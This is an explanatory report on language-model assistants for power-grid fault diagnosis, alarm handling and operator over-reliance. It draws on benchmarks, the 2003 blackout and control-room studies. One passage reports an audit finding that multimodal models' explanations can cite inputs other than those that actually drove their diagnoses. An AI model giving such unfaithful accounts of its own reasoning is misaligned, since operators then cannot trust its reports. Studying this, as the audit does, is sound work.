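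Language models can also suggest candidate actions when a full search takes too long. The wildfire study's grid is small enough to search, with just over a million ways to open at most three of its 186 lines and transformers. Planning over several hours, with crews and generators to move, multiplies the possibilities, and on LARA's 33-node network the solver did not solve the problem within an hour. A solver can also start from a language model's candidate and either improve it or, if time runs out, return it unchanged.

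Supporters also claim that language models can explain a result. A solver's output for the two lines would include the value of one more megawatt of secure transfer, $30 an hour, in a table that few operators would consult during a shift. An assistant could tell the operator that the expensive generator is running only because line B must be able to carry everything if line A trips. Chowdhury and Li's framework generates its explanations of chosen and rejected plans from the same figures used to compare them, so an operator can check the explanations against those figures. But such an explanation can cover only what the software evaluated, so it will leave out the crew on section 2 if the model of the feeder does not include them.

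## Detecting, locating and explaining faults

A restoration plan after a storm starts from a known fault, such as a damaged section of a feeder. Relays, operators and crews must first detect the fault, clear it (disconnect it from every source of current), locate it and explain why it happened. These tasks have very different deadlines, and a language model is useful for only some of them.

| Task | Time available | What does it now | What a language model could add |
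|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Milliseconds for a relay, minutes for an operator | Relays, SCADA alarms, customers' calls | Summaries of alarms and calls |
| Clearing | About a tenth of a second | Relays with circuit breakers, fuses | Nothing |
| Finding | Seconds to hours | Relays, signal analysis, crews on patrol | Places mentioned in calls and notes |
| Explaining | Minutes to months | Operators and protection engineers | Searches of past events, draft explanations |

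The research literature divides the work slightly differently, into detection, classification and location (*Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults*, 2025). Classification means identifying the type of fault, such as whether one phase has touched the ground or two phases have touched each other. All three tasks use electrical signals. Explaining the fault usually also requires other information, such as the weather, maintenance history and relay settings.

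### What relays and signal analysis do

Many transmission lines have a distance relay at each end. According to *Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025), the relay has to determine whether there is a fault on its own line and, if so, of which type. It measures voltage and current at its end and calculates the impedance of the path to the fault and back. If the short circuit itself has no resistance, the position follows directly:

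m = Z(measured) / Z(line)

where m is the fraction of the line between the relay and the fault. If a 50 km line has an impedance of 20 ohms and the relay measures 8, the fault is 40% of the way along, at 20 km. But a tree touching the line adds resistance of its own, and current arriving from the far end distorts the measurement. Engineers therefore usually set the relay to trip at once only for faults in about the first 80% of the line. For faults that appear farther away it waits a few tenths of a second, so that a closer relay can act first.

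In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026), a small neural network trained on the same kinds of signal classified faults with F1 scores between 0.987 and 0.996 for every type (F1 combines missed and wrong classifications, and 1 is perfect). The network reported a fault in only 3 of 117,286 stretches of signal from before a fault began. According to the paper, this should not be treated as a rate of false trips, because the test data contained no harmless disturbances, such as ordinary switching, and the simulation left out the relay's trip logic. The network located faults most accurately near the middle of the line and least accurately near the ends, where a small error can put the fault on the neighbouring line.

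*EvEMTBench* (2026) reports less favourable results. On two of its test grids, the selected detectors missed 19% to 26% of the time windows that contained a fault. A relay doesn't need to detect a fault in every window, so the share of whole faults missed could be much lower. On a different family of cases from the one used in training, the detectors reported a fault in nearly every window, including the healthy ones, so they missed almost nothing but were useless for telling a fault from normal operation.

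Signal analysis can also identify the source of an oscillation, information that Spanish operators lacked before the blackout. Singhvi (2025), in *Control Center of the Future*, describes an EPRI tool that combines three methods of tracing an oscillation through phasor measurements. It estimates the source's location, attaches a confidence index, and indicates whether the fault lies in the control of active or reactive power. One use case covers two 2023 oscillations, at 0.21 and 0.25 Hz, that came from solar plants with batteries.

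In March 2026, EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) showed ChatGPT diagnosing a single-phase fault from a screenshot of a waveform. This may help an engineer who is learning to read waveforms, but in a control room the relay has usually already identified the faulted phase from the measurements themselves.

### How one fault becomes a flood of alarms

Suppose lightning strikes line A, one of the two parallel lines that carry 60 MW each to the city. The relays at both ends trip their breakers. Voltage dips across the area, and each substation that measures the dip sends an alarm. Line B now carries 120 MW, which sets off its overload alarm, and then the contingency analysis issues a warning. Factory motors stop, backup supplies start, and communications equipment restarts and reports the restart. All of these alarms are correct, but the operator has only one fault to deal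 with.

Control rooms log many alarms even without a storm. *Topic 3 Control Room of the Future* (Kelly, 2024) reports 8.8 million alarm records in two months, or roughly 6,000 an hour, from a project with AEMO, the grid company that runs Australia's main electricity market. Most came from communications and computer systems, and AEMO's software hides many low-priority records from its operators. Kroposki says an assistant should help with floods of alarms, such as 1,000 an hour.

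An assistant that groups these alarms starts with a list like the following, which is invented and much shortened:

| Time | Alarm | What grouping makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Line A west, relay trip | Start of the incident |
| 14:02:11 | Line A west, breaker open | Expected after the relay trip |
| 14:02:11 | Line A east, relay trip | Same line, so same incident |
| 14:02:11 | Line A east, breaker open | Expected after the relay trip |
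| 14:02:11 | City substation, low voltage | Connected to line A, so same incident |
| 14:02:12 | Line B, 120 MW, limit 100 MW | Consequence that needs action |
| 14:02:13 | Breaker open, substation 200 km away | Planned maintenance, so separate |

The software first matches every alarm to a piece of equipment. Alarm texts are short, full of abbreviations and often cut off, so a language model may help with the matching if it has the grid company's dictionary of terms. The software also removes repeats at this stage. A loose contact can produce a chattering alarm, which switches on and off hundreds of times, and the operator needs to see it only once, with a count.

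The software next collects the alarms that arrive within a short period of the first trip, but their time stamps can be too coarse to show the order of events. In Kelly's project, the SCADA data were precise to one second and the outage records to one minute, and the team had to align the clocks by hand. A relay and its breaker operate in about a tenth of a second, so all their alarms can carry the same time stamp. Only the relays' own records or a separate fault recorder then show which event came first.

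Grouping alarms by time alone would also combine those from two lightning strikes at opposite ends of the country. The software therefore uses a map of network connections to group alarms only if they come from the same equipment or from equipment no more than a few connections apart. It also checks the list of planned outages. In Kelly's project, a breaker that opened for maintenance could look the same as one that opened because of a fault, so the team added a flag for planned work.

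Relay logic comes last. For each possible cause, the software works out which relays should have tripped and which breakers should have opened, and compares that with the alarms that arrived. A simple way to score a cause h is

cost(h) = U + M + k · F

where U is the number of alarms that h leaves unexplained, M the number of alarms that h should have produced but that never arrived, F the number of equipment failures that h has to assume, and k the penalty for each such failure. A short circuit on line A explains every alarm in the table except the distant breaker, which the outage list accounts for, so its cost is zero.

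Ordinary code groups alarms better than a language model would, because it applies the same rules every time and an engineer can test them. A language model can then summarize the result in a sentence or two: "Line A tripped at both ends at 14:02:11, probably because of a short circuit. Line B is carrying 120 MW against a limit of 100 MW." The summary should link to each alarm behind it, including those that the software put in other groups.

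### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a filter examines alarms one at a time and flags those that seem to concern a real fault. Of 1,000 alarms in an hour, 5 concern real faults. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Alarms | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concern a real fault | 5 | 4.75 |
| Do not | 995 | 49.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 54.5 |

The operator gets about 55 flags, of which fewer than 9% are right (4.75 / 54.5). In general the share of correct flags is

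s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

where s is the share of real cases caught, f the share of the others wrongly flagged, and b the base rate, meaning how common real cases are. With a base rate of 0.5%, the large number of irrelevant alarms swamps the few that matter. For half of the flags to be right, the filter would have to cut its false-flag rate from 5% to just under 0.5%.

The problem does not show up in accuracy, the share of all alarms sorted correctly. This filter is 95% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

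Kelly's team trained a small neural network to decide whether an alarm belonged to an incident, and reported about 93% accuracy on 82 test records. Of those records, 66 did not belong to an incident, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 80%. The network made about six errors and could have missed anywhere from none to six of the 16 incident alarms, depending on how many of the errors were false flags. Kelly acknowledges the small sample and asks for tests on more data. The test set also had a far higher share of incident alarms (one in five) than a live control room would, so even a good result on it would be weak evidence of how many flags operators could trust.

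Grouping alarms makes each flag more likely to be right because operators then judge incidents instead of single alarms. If the 1,000 alarms form 40 groups and one is a real fault, a filter with the same error rates flags about three groups, and about a third of its flags are right. An operator can check three groups in a few minutes. However, a mistake hides a whole incident instead of one alarm.

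A grid company can also raise the base rate by removing useless alarms. A talk at a 2018 NERC conference set out seven steps for doing this with a spreadsheet, including dealing with the most troublesome alarms and documenting those that remain. If this removed half of the 1,000 alarms and none of the important ones, the share of flags that are correct would rise from under 9% to about 16%, with no change to the filter.

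None of these methods helps with an incident that barely shows up in the alarms. On 8 June 2023, AEMO's operators logged a non-credible contingency, a loss of equipment so unlikely that operators don't normally prepare for it. The number of alarms hardly rose, so software that looked for spikes would have missed it. Kelly's team found the relevant alarms by working backwards from the operators' log.

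### aLLarMa and SEA-IT

EPRI built aLLarMa to answer questions about alarms and the network in one place. Singhvi lists the problems the system has to overcome. General language models don't recognise much of the vocabulary in alarm texts, the alarms sit in a different database from the network model, grid companies cannot send their network data outside the company to train the most capable models, and operators cannot accept invented answers to important questions.

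aLLarMa joins the data in a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the links between them. A line links to its breakers, each breaker to a substation, and each alarm to the equipment that produced it. When an operator asks which alarms came from equipment connected to line A in the past ten minutes, a language model turns the question into a database query. The database runs the query and returns the matching records, and the language model puts them into readable text, with tables and a diagram.

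EPRI claims that the design eliminates hallucinations, but its slides give no error rates. An answer can also mislead even if every alarm in it is real. If the language model writes a query that covers line A but leaves out its breakers, the operator gets a list that is missing the most useful alarms.

An early prototype from EPRI and its Australian partners, with the same basic design, depended heavily on the query step. It ran Llama 3 on invented alarms because security rules prohibited using AEMO's data with language models. It correctly listed devices and substations, but Kelly explains that the team had matched certain prompts to queries designed in advance, and that freely typed questions would not have produced accurate answers.

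The newer application has a public demonstration site. By March 2026 it could find chattering alarms and voltage alarms, sort alarms by hour, and give a long explanation to a novice or a short one to an expert. EPRI had also added basic suggested actions, which need stronger evidence than a search does. Shah, Kelly and Tang published a benchmark in *aLLarMa* with sections on retrieval and modification. Judging by their names, these sections concern reading and changing data rather than finding the cause of a fault. The researchers ran the benchmark on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card and on a 240-watt appliance, which is encouraging for American control rooms because security rules prevent them from using the cloud. *Al Lar Ma* (Kelly, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents the application for use with real-time data, but EPRI's presentations do not name a control room whose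 operators use it on shift.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL, is developing SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool) as the alarm component of eGridGPT. It adds a location, a priority and the time available for action to each alarm. Choi (2026) says in *Control Room of the Future* that the tool has Department of Energy funding and runs an AI model on the laboratory's premises. He adds that training data is scarce because confidentiality agreements protect most grid data.

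Kroposki's slides contain a sample exchange. An operator suspects a disturbance and asks SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool searches the alarm database and operating instructions, calls other programs through MCP, and replies with three findings, each with a yes-or-no question:

- Lines at many substations are down and no measurements are arriving. Restart the communications link?
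- Transmission lines are overloading. Run the power flow again?
- Frequency is falling. Redispatch the generators under automatic control?

It then warns that demand will rise within two hours and that a first-level energy emergency is possible, and it shows the relevant NERC procedure.

The exchange puts alarms, forecasts and procedures in one reply, which could save an operator several searches. But its first finding undermines the second. If measurements have stopped arriving, the lines may still be in service and only the link may have failed. A power flow calculated from missing or old values could then show overloads that do not exist. An operator should restart the link first and then check again. The operator also gives the same "Y" to running a power flow, which changes nothing on the grid, and to redispatch, which changes the output of real generators. Neither presentation gives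 test results for SEA-IT.

### Tests of language models on diagnosis

Few published tests closely resemble what an operator would ask. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* tests GridDebugAgent on 39 failures. These are overloads, bad voltages and power flows that do not converge, so they mostly test the repair of a simulated grid. The tests below deal more directly with causes.

*Construction and Application of Multi-Agent Large Language Model* describes a system in which several language-model agents work together to diagnose faults inside power transformers, using a knowledge graph of past cases. The system diagnosed 86% of 100 cases correctly. The reported improvement over BERT, a much older and smaller language model, was 33%. BERT scored 53% if that means percentage points, or about 65% if it means a relative gain. With only 100 cases, the system's true accuracy could plausibly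 be anywhere from about 78% to 91%. Experts rated the answers 50% higher on average when the system used the knowledge graph. A transformer specialist could use such a tool as a second opinion, but the 14 wrong diagnoses matter more to an operator who has to decide whether to put the transformer back into service.

*Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tests a task closer to the alarm flood, although its alarms come from simulated telephone networks. Because a program generates every incident, the true cause is known exactly. Methods had to name the most likely cause and could offer two more:

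| Method | Right cause in top three | Right cause, site power losses only (first answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 62.5% | 0% |
| Method that uses timing | 72.5% | Not 0% only if it traces connections |
| Methods that trace network connections | Not comparable | 100% and 83% |

Allowing three answers instead of one raised the timing method's accuracy from 45% to 72.5% but barely improved a language model's. On the first answer, the language model was also less accurate than a simple rule based on each alarm's severity label.

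The power losses explain the zero, because a site without power sends no alarm and any method that picks its answer from the list of alarms must fail. The successful methods started from the equipment that did raise alarms, followed the connections, and considered a site whose devices had all stopped reporting at once. On a grid, the same problem arises when a substation loses its communications or its own power supply. Alarms can also stop because the alarm software has failed, as it did in Ohio before the August 2003 blackout. An assistant therefore needs a list of the equipment that should be reporting, as well as the alarms that arrived.

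*Task-Conditional Faithfulness Auditing of Multimodal LLMs for Grid Diagnosis* (2026) tests the explanations given by models that accept more than one kind of input, such as text and images. The audit compares the inputs cited in a model's explanation with those that actually influenced its diagnosis. Under stress, the explanations can look better than the model's actual use of its inputs. Misleading or conflicting text affected models differently, while targeted correction improved both the diagnoses and their basis in the data. An operator may read that a diagnosis rests on the relay record when a sentence in an old log mostly determined it. The researchers have not yet tried the audit in a grid company's own work.

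### Distribution: calls, meters and crew notes

Distribution networks have fewer instruments than transmission lines, so the first sign of a fault may be a customer's telephone call. Many smart meters also send a message as they lose power. Outage software traces the network back from the affected customers towards the substation and looks for the nearest device that feeds them all. If nine houses behind one fuse lose power and their neighbours do not, the fuse has probably blown.

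That inference depends on knowing which transformer supplies each house. If the records put one of the nine houses on the wrong branch, the nearest device they appear to share will be one closer to the substation, and the operator may send the crew to the wrong place. Alabama Power corrected such records by comparing meter voltages, according to EPRI's *Success Stories 2025-2020* (2025). Voltages at houses on the same transformer tend to rise and fall together, so a meter that follows a different pattern is probably on another transformer. EPRI credits the corrections with helping to isolate faults faster. The method is conventional data analysis, but the corrected records would also help an assistant that answers questions about outages.

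Faults are getting harder to locate precisely. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) attributes this to solar panels and batteries, which connect through power electronics. They can feed a fault from several directions, often with less current than a conventional generator would. According to the paper, researchers have reported high accuracy for machine-learning methods but rarely separate the effects of the model, its input data, measurement errors and fault resistance. A method that works on simulated low-resistance short circuits may do much worse on a high-resistance fault, such as a branch touching the line.

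Language models are suited to handling the written reports of faults. For example, a caller might report a bang behind the school, and a crew might note "tree on line past pole 47, fuse replaced". An assistant could extract the place, time and likely cause from both reports, match the reports to the map, and point out that the crew found the same tree problem in the spring. It should keep the original wording, because the next crew may go to a different place if "past pole 47" becomes "near pole 47".

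Some calls must reach an operator whatever score the software gives them. A broken line lying on dry ground may pass too little current for a relay to detect, so it stays live and can kill anyone who touches it. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report from a committee of relay engineers, lists neural networks for detecting these faults as an emerging application. Until such detection is dependable, a single call about a fallen line may be the only alarm, so a filter that waits for a second report would be dangerous.

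### A wrong trip that looks like a second fault

Suppose lightning strikes line A again, but this time a relay on line B trips as well and the city loses all 120 MW. Both relays and both breakers on line A have operated. On line B, only the relay and breaker at the west end have. Applying the cost formula to these six alarms gives three candidates:

| Explanation | Unexplained alarms | Missing alarms | Assumed equipment failures | Cost |
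|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on A only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Faults on A and B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fault on A, wrong trip on B | 0 | 0 | 1 | k |

If k is 1, the software reports that the relay on line B tripped wrongly, perhaps because it measured the distance to the fault on line A incorrectly. But the software counts two alarms as missing on the assumption that a fault on line B would trip the relays at both ends. The city's generator is idle, and once line A has opened, almost no current can reach line B from the city. The relay at that end might therefore not trip during a real fault, in which case the second explanation should carry no penalty. A failed communications link could also prevent the alarms from arriving.

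If line B is healthy, the operator can restore up to 100 MW to the city by putting it back into service. If it has a fault, doing so causes another short circuit and endangers anyone near the line. Leaving a healthy line out of service is the less dangerous mistake, though it prolongs the blackout.

The relay's recording can usually show whether line B had a real fault or tripped wrongly. A real fault would show high current and low voltage continuing after line A had cleared, while a wrong trip would typically coincide with the fault on line A. SCADA's one-second time stamps are too coarse to distinguish the two. A good assistant would give both explanations, ask for the recording and advise against re-energising line B until someone has read it. A fluent account of "two lightning strikes" would be worse than no account, because it would give the operator no reason to check the recording.

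Conventional tools have made more progress on this problem, though mostly in analysis after the event. PSRC describes a classifier for detecting wrong relay operations. Engineers trained it on 3,495 simulated events of seven types and tested it on 81 real events, which covered only two types. EPRI is experimenting with agents that run short-circuit simulations, test every element of a relay that has misoperated, and list which ones pass in a table that an engineer can check line by line the next day.

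### Generator trips and the repeated cause

When a generator trips, grid operators see the lost megawatts and the fall in frequency. They also need to know how long the unit will be out, which only the plant's staff can tell them. The plant's operator may face many alarms from pumps, valves and the turbine, most of them consequences of the shutdown. Many plants record which protective signal came first, but that signal may be a symptom of another fault. A low oil pressure signal that trips a turbine, for example, may come from a failed pump, a blocked filter or a faulty sensor.

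An assistant could trace the trip backwards through the plant's control logic, the rules that determine which signals stop the machine, and then search the manuals and maintenance records for each possible cause. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) covers an assistant for plants whose control systems have no connection to outside networks. Its lessons concern which sources to treat as authoritative and limits on retrieval, which both matter after a trip, when an old drawing and the current control program may show different functions for the same signal.

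NERC's 2024 white paper gives an example of how a search through past events can mislead. A generator has lost output several times for the same reason, and an AI tool attributes the latest loss to that reason too, although the cause is different. The guess is a sensible starting point, but it becomes an error when nobody checks it against measurements from the latest loss.

Suppose a blocked cooling-water filter caused four of the last five losses, so the assistant gives it an 80% chance. The water temperature was normal today. That happens in 5% of losses from a blocked filter and in 90% of losses from other causes. The revised chance is

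0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 18%

One reading has made the leading explanation unlikely. An assistant that only retrieves similar reports would never request that reading, yet its answer would look well sourced because of the four old reports.

The alarm matcher in Kelly's project has the same weakness. It compares alarms by location, category, priority, equipment and on-off status, and shows the operator the distance between the new alarm and a past one. A distance of zero means that all five match. But two trips of the same generator can match in all five and have different causes, because none of the five describes a cause. The distance helps the operator see that something similar has happened before, but the operator could easily mistake it for a measure of confidence in the diagnosis.

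A wrong diagnosis can also make the same diagnosis look better supported next time. If the operator accepts "blocked filter" and it goes into the log, the next search will return five cases instead of four. The log should therefore separate suspected causes from those an engineer has confirmed by inspection, and the assistant should count only the confirmed cases.

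## Over-reliance and the harm it can do

Over-reliance means following an assistant when the operator's own judgement or a check would have done better. An example is an operator who logs "blocked filter" because the assistant suggested it, without looking at the water temperature. That reading would have lowered the chance of a blocked filter from 80% to 18%.

Trust is justified when following the assistant gives better results than anything else the operator could do in the time available. For example, an operator has no reason to recalculate the flows on 4,000 lines by hand after a solver has converged. The opposite of over-reliance is under-use, when an operator ignores advice that would have improved the decision. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-use "disuse" in a paper on automation written long before language models. They found that workload and the reliability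 of the automation affect how well people monitor it, but individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use a tool and when.

A single outcome doesn't show whether an operator relied too much on the assistant. One operator might check a proposal against the recorded breaker positions, find no conflict and carry it out, then learn that one position was wrong in every system the grid company has. The outcome is bad, but no available check would have prevented it. Another might approve ten switching orders without reading them and be lucky that all ten are correct. That operator will probably approve the eleventh in the same way. To measure reliance, researchers have to compare many decisions with those similar operators make without the assistant.

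### How operators come to rely too much

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s, used the term automation bias for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for other information. This habit leads to two kinds of error.

An operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice that other available information contradicts. For example, if an assistant's network model still contains the third line that crews have disconnected, the assistant will report that the 120 MW transfer is secure. The SCADA display shows two lines, but an operator who reads only the report will leave the transfer at 120 MW.

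In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the assistant did not flag it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch the gauges of a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid failed to prompt them, they caught only about 60% of the events, while students with the same gauges but no aid caught nearly all of them. Trained operators would probably miss fewer events than students, but they also have far more to watch.

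Rare errors are especially hard to catch. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after people had repeatedly used automation that worked correctly, and treated wrong advice and missing advice as separate problems. If an assistant is right 99% of the time and gives an operator two recommendations per shift, the operator will receive a wrong one about every 50 shifts. After several months of good advice, the operator will have little reason to expect it.

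Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and traced both kinds of error to attention. People monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, as when a grid operator is on the phone to a power plant while an assistant watches the voltages. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, so experience alone does not prevent it.

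Paying less attention to a reliable tool is often sensible. An operator who watches a tool that is right 99% of the time as closely as one that is right 70% of the time has less attention left for the rest of the grid. Paying less attention becomes dangerous when conditions change and the tool gets much less reliable, but the operator doesn't start watching it more closely.

An operator can also lose track of the grid's state when all the advice is good. Say an assistant proposes the 20 MW redispatch for the two lines at two o'clock, and the operator approves it without working it out. At four, the generator near the city trips. An operator who had worked out the redispatch would know at once that the grid was no longer N-1 secure, but this operator would first have to find out why that generator was running.

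Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. They can measure it by asking operators questions during a simulation, as PNNL did in training sessions with four utilities. CIGRE, drawing partly on experience in financial markets, has a similar concern about AI in grid operation: people who oversee decisions less may understand the consequences less well. But an operator with a thousand unread alarms doesn't have good situation awareness either, and a short, correct summary could improve it. Whether an assistant helps or harms awareness therefore depends partly on how overloaded the operator already was.

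Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to take over when the automation can't cope. But skills fade without practice, and reliable automation gives operators few chances to practise. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training.

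Relying on an AI assistant could also deprive new operators of practice, because operators learn much of the job on shift. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes the training at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and a large part of the German one. No outside course teaches everything the job requires, so TenneT trains its operators itself. Regular operators handle the simpler cases of congestion (flows that would overload a line or transformer), often under supervision, and senior operators handle the hard ones. An assistant would probably handle the simple cases best, so newcomers would lose the cases they learn from before senior operators lost any of theirs.

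Operators can lose some skills without harm. They stopped calculating power flows by hand long ago, and solvers do it better. But they still need a sense of what a plausible result looks like, so that they notice when one is wrong. An assistant that explains its proposals might help newcomers develop that sense, if they read the explanations.

### How a good average can hide a bad day

An assistant can improve most decisions and still do harm in the events that matter most. Let p be the probability that its advice is right, w the share of right advice that the operator rejects, and c the share of wrong advice that the operator corrects. Operator and assistant together reach the right decision with probability

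p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

If the advice is right 95% of the time, an operator who rejects 2% of right advice and corrects 20% of wrong advice will make the right decision about 94% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20).

In an unusual event, such as an ice storm that has taken out several lines, the advice may be right only half the time. If the operator relies on the advice as much as usual, the joint success rate falls to 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.20, or 59%. An unaided operator might succeed 80% of the time in the same event.

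| Unusual event | Share of all cases | Right decisions with the assistant | Right decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Advice is wrong | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 59% | 80% |

The assistant adds 9 percentage points when its advice is right but takes away 30 when it is wrong, because the operator accepts wrong advice in cases he or she would otherwise have got right. (The 40% figures assume that an unaided operator does equally well in both kinds of case, but the totals don't depend on this.) The aided operator would match the unaided one only if the advice were right about 77% of the time or the operator corrected 62% of the wrong advice.

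Being more suspicious of all advice is a poor solution. If the operator rejects 10% of correct advice to catch 60% of wrong advice, success in the unusual event rises to 75%, still below 80%, while success on ordinary days falls from 94% to about 89%. The operator has to recognise when the assistant has become less reliable, which is difficult if its advice sounds equally confident in both situations.

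A grid company that looked only at averages would miss the problem. If one decision in 100 falls in an unusual event, and an unaided operator is right 90% of the time on ordinary days, the assistant raises overall success from 89.9% to 93.7%. Over 10,000 decisions, that means about 406 fewer ordinary mistakes and 21 more in unusual events. The assistant does more harm than good overall if a mistake in an unusual event does more than about 19 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is easily possible, because an ordinary mistake may mean a few hundred dollars of unnecessary redispatch, while a mistake in an ice storm can leave a city without power.

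Loss of skill would make the harm harder to see. If, after some years, unaided operators succeeded in only 65% of unusual events and those with the assistant corrected only 10% of its wrong advice, joint success would be 54%. The gap between unaided and assisted operators would shrink from 21 points to 11 although both groups had got worse, so a comparison made then would make the assistant look better than it should.

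All these inputs are illustrative, and the values of w and c for grid operators are unknown. Many operators would probably become more careful once they recognised an ice storm as unusual, which would raise c. The formula also measures only whether decisions are right, so it omits any benefit from reaching them sooner with the assistant.

### August 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. It shows what can happen when operators depend on a tool that has stopped working, although no language model was involved. The official inquiry, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), concluded that the blackout could have been prevented.

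Much of the blame fell on FirstEnergy, a grid company in Ohio. At about 14:14, the software that produced and logged alarms in its control room failed without alerting the operators. At 15:05:41, a 345 kV line touched a tree and tripped, and two more high-voltage lines tripped the same way within 40 minutes. The operators did not know the lines were out and "took no action", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

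NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) states that FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software. Neighbouring control rooms telephoned them about line trips and strange readings, but the operators, whose alarm screen was quiet, did not put the calls together, which was an error of omission on a large scale.

They also had about 50 minutes to notice the failure and warn the neighbouring control rooms before the first of those lines tripped. BTW Media, drawing on the official chronology, notes that the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05.

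The lack of alarms was itself a sign that the alarm system might have failed. If a working alarm system produces 20 alarms an hour at random times, the chance of none arriving in half an hour is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if the system breaks down in only one half-hour out of 1,000, a silent half-hour means a 96% chance that it has failed.

An assistant that filters alarms would remove much of this clue, and the more unimportant alarms it leaves out, the harder it is to notice when it has stopped working. A working assistant that reports one important event an hour on average will be silent in 61% of half-hour periods. With the same breakdown rate, half an hour of silence raises the chance that it has failed only from 0.10% to 0.16%.

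A language model could make such a failure even harder to notice. The FirstEnergy software stopped issuing alarms, but an assistant that has lost its live data can still answer questions. If the latest record in its database is an hour old, it may correctly report that it finds no new violations in the data, and an operator may take that to mean that the grid is secure now.

The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. The task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* found that FirstEnergy did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis and had no procedures for telling operators whether their monitoring tools were working. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) also lists line maintenance and a lack of reactive power among the causes in the final report. Working alarms would have given the operators a better chance to act, but the trees would still have been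 too close to the lines. The case is therefore good evidence that a lack of alarms can mislead operators, but weaker evidence about how much over-reliance contributed to the blackout.

### Studies with grid operators

No known trial has measured how often grid operators follow wrong advice from a language model. The closest studies involve other kinds of software, and most measure how easy it is to use.

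*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tests GridOptions, an optimisation tool that TenneT has installed in a control room. The tool predicts congestion over the next 24 hours and offers several switching strategies to prevent it, with evidence for and against each. Its designers argue that having operators compare options, instead of accepting or rejecting a single one, reduces both over-reliance and under-use.

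All eight senior operators who use the tool took part, one at a time, in the control room. Each worked through 11 small tasks with it. None failed a task, although some needed help, and their average score was 90 out of 100. Three then did freer tasks while the researchers recorded them. These three rated their workload at 0 out of 100 and the tool's usability at 92. Trust among all eight was moderate, at 69, and they were neutral about relying on AI.

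These results are good evidence that operators can use GridOptions easily, but not that it reduces their workload. The researchers did not measure workload without the tool, and they chose two of the three raters for having done especially well in the first part. The tasks tested whether operators could navigate the software, not whether they made better decisions about the grid. Most importantly for over-reliance, the tool never gave poor advice during the test. Viebahn and colleagues suggest studying this next, and add that the results might differ under high workload or stress.

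In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last steps of opening a substation diagram and checking exactly which breakers to switch, because they already knew the switching actions. This saves time and is reasonable if the actions are the same as before. But if the tool proposed a slightly different set, an operator who skipped the diagram could miss the difference.

Koster's observations suggest that operators at TenneT still do a lot of checking. He followed eight of them over two half-shifts and saw a case of congestion that no forecast had predicted. The senior operator isolated part of the grid to reroute the flows, a fix described as "quick and dirty" because it temporarily increased the risk. The operator then compared forecasts with live measurements in several programs to find the cause. Operators made such comparisons before deciding, to check both the software's output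 and their own choice, because they bear the responsibility.

Constant cross-checking protects against over-reliance, but it takes a lot of time and attention, and the grid stays at risk until the operator has a final solution. TenneT and other grid companies want a single AI-supported interface that would reduce the need for it. Operators would lose nothing if software did the part of this work that is only finding numbers scattered across different programs. But other checks compare independent sources. If the new interface takes both values from the same database, they will always match, and the comparison will no longer catch errors in that database.

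Time pressure makes checking harder. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to operators at TenneT think aloud as they worked. As an event gets closer, forecasts become more certain but operators have less time. In the formula, p tends to rise while c tends to fall. Better forecasts might make up for the lost checking in a routine event, but not when the software's analysis of the event is wrong.

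A study at PNNL found the opposite behaviour. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend ways of resolving contingency violations. The only participant was a research engineer with control-room experience. Over two days, he solved six scenarios in a simulated control room, each once with ACAT and once without. Each trial lasted about ten minutes.

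The participant mostly ignored ACAT's recommendations and relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge. He was slightly faster without ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant. Variations in his heart rate suggested that ACAT slightly increased his mental effort early in each trial, possibly because he was examining recommendations he did not trust.

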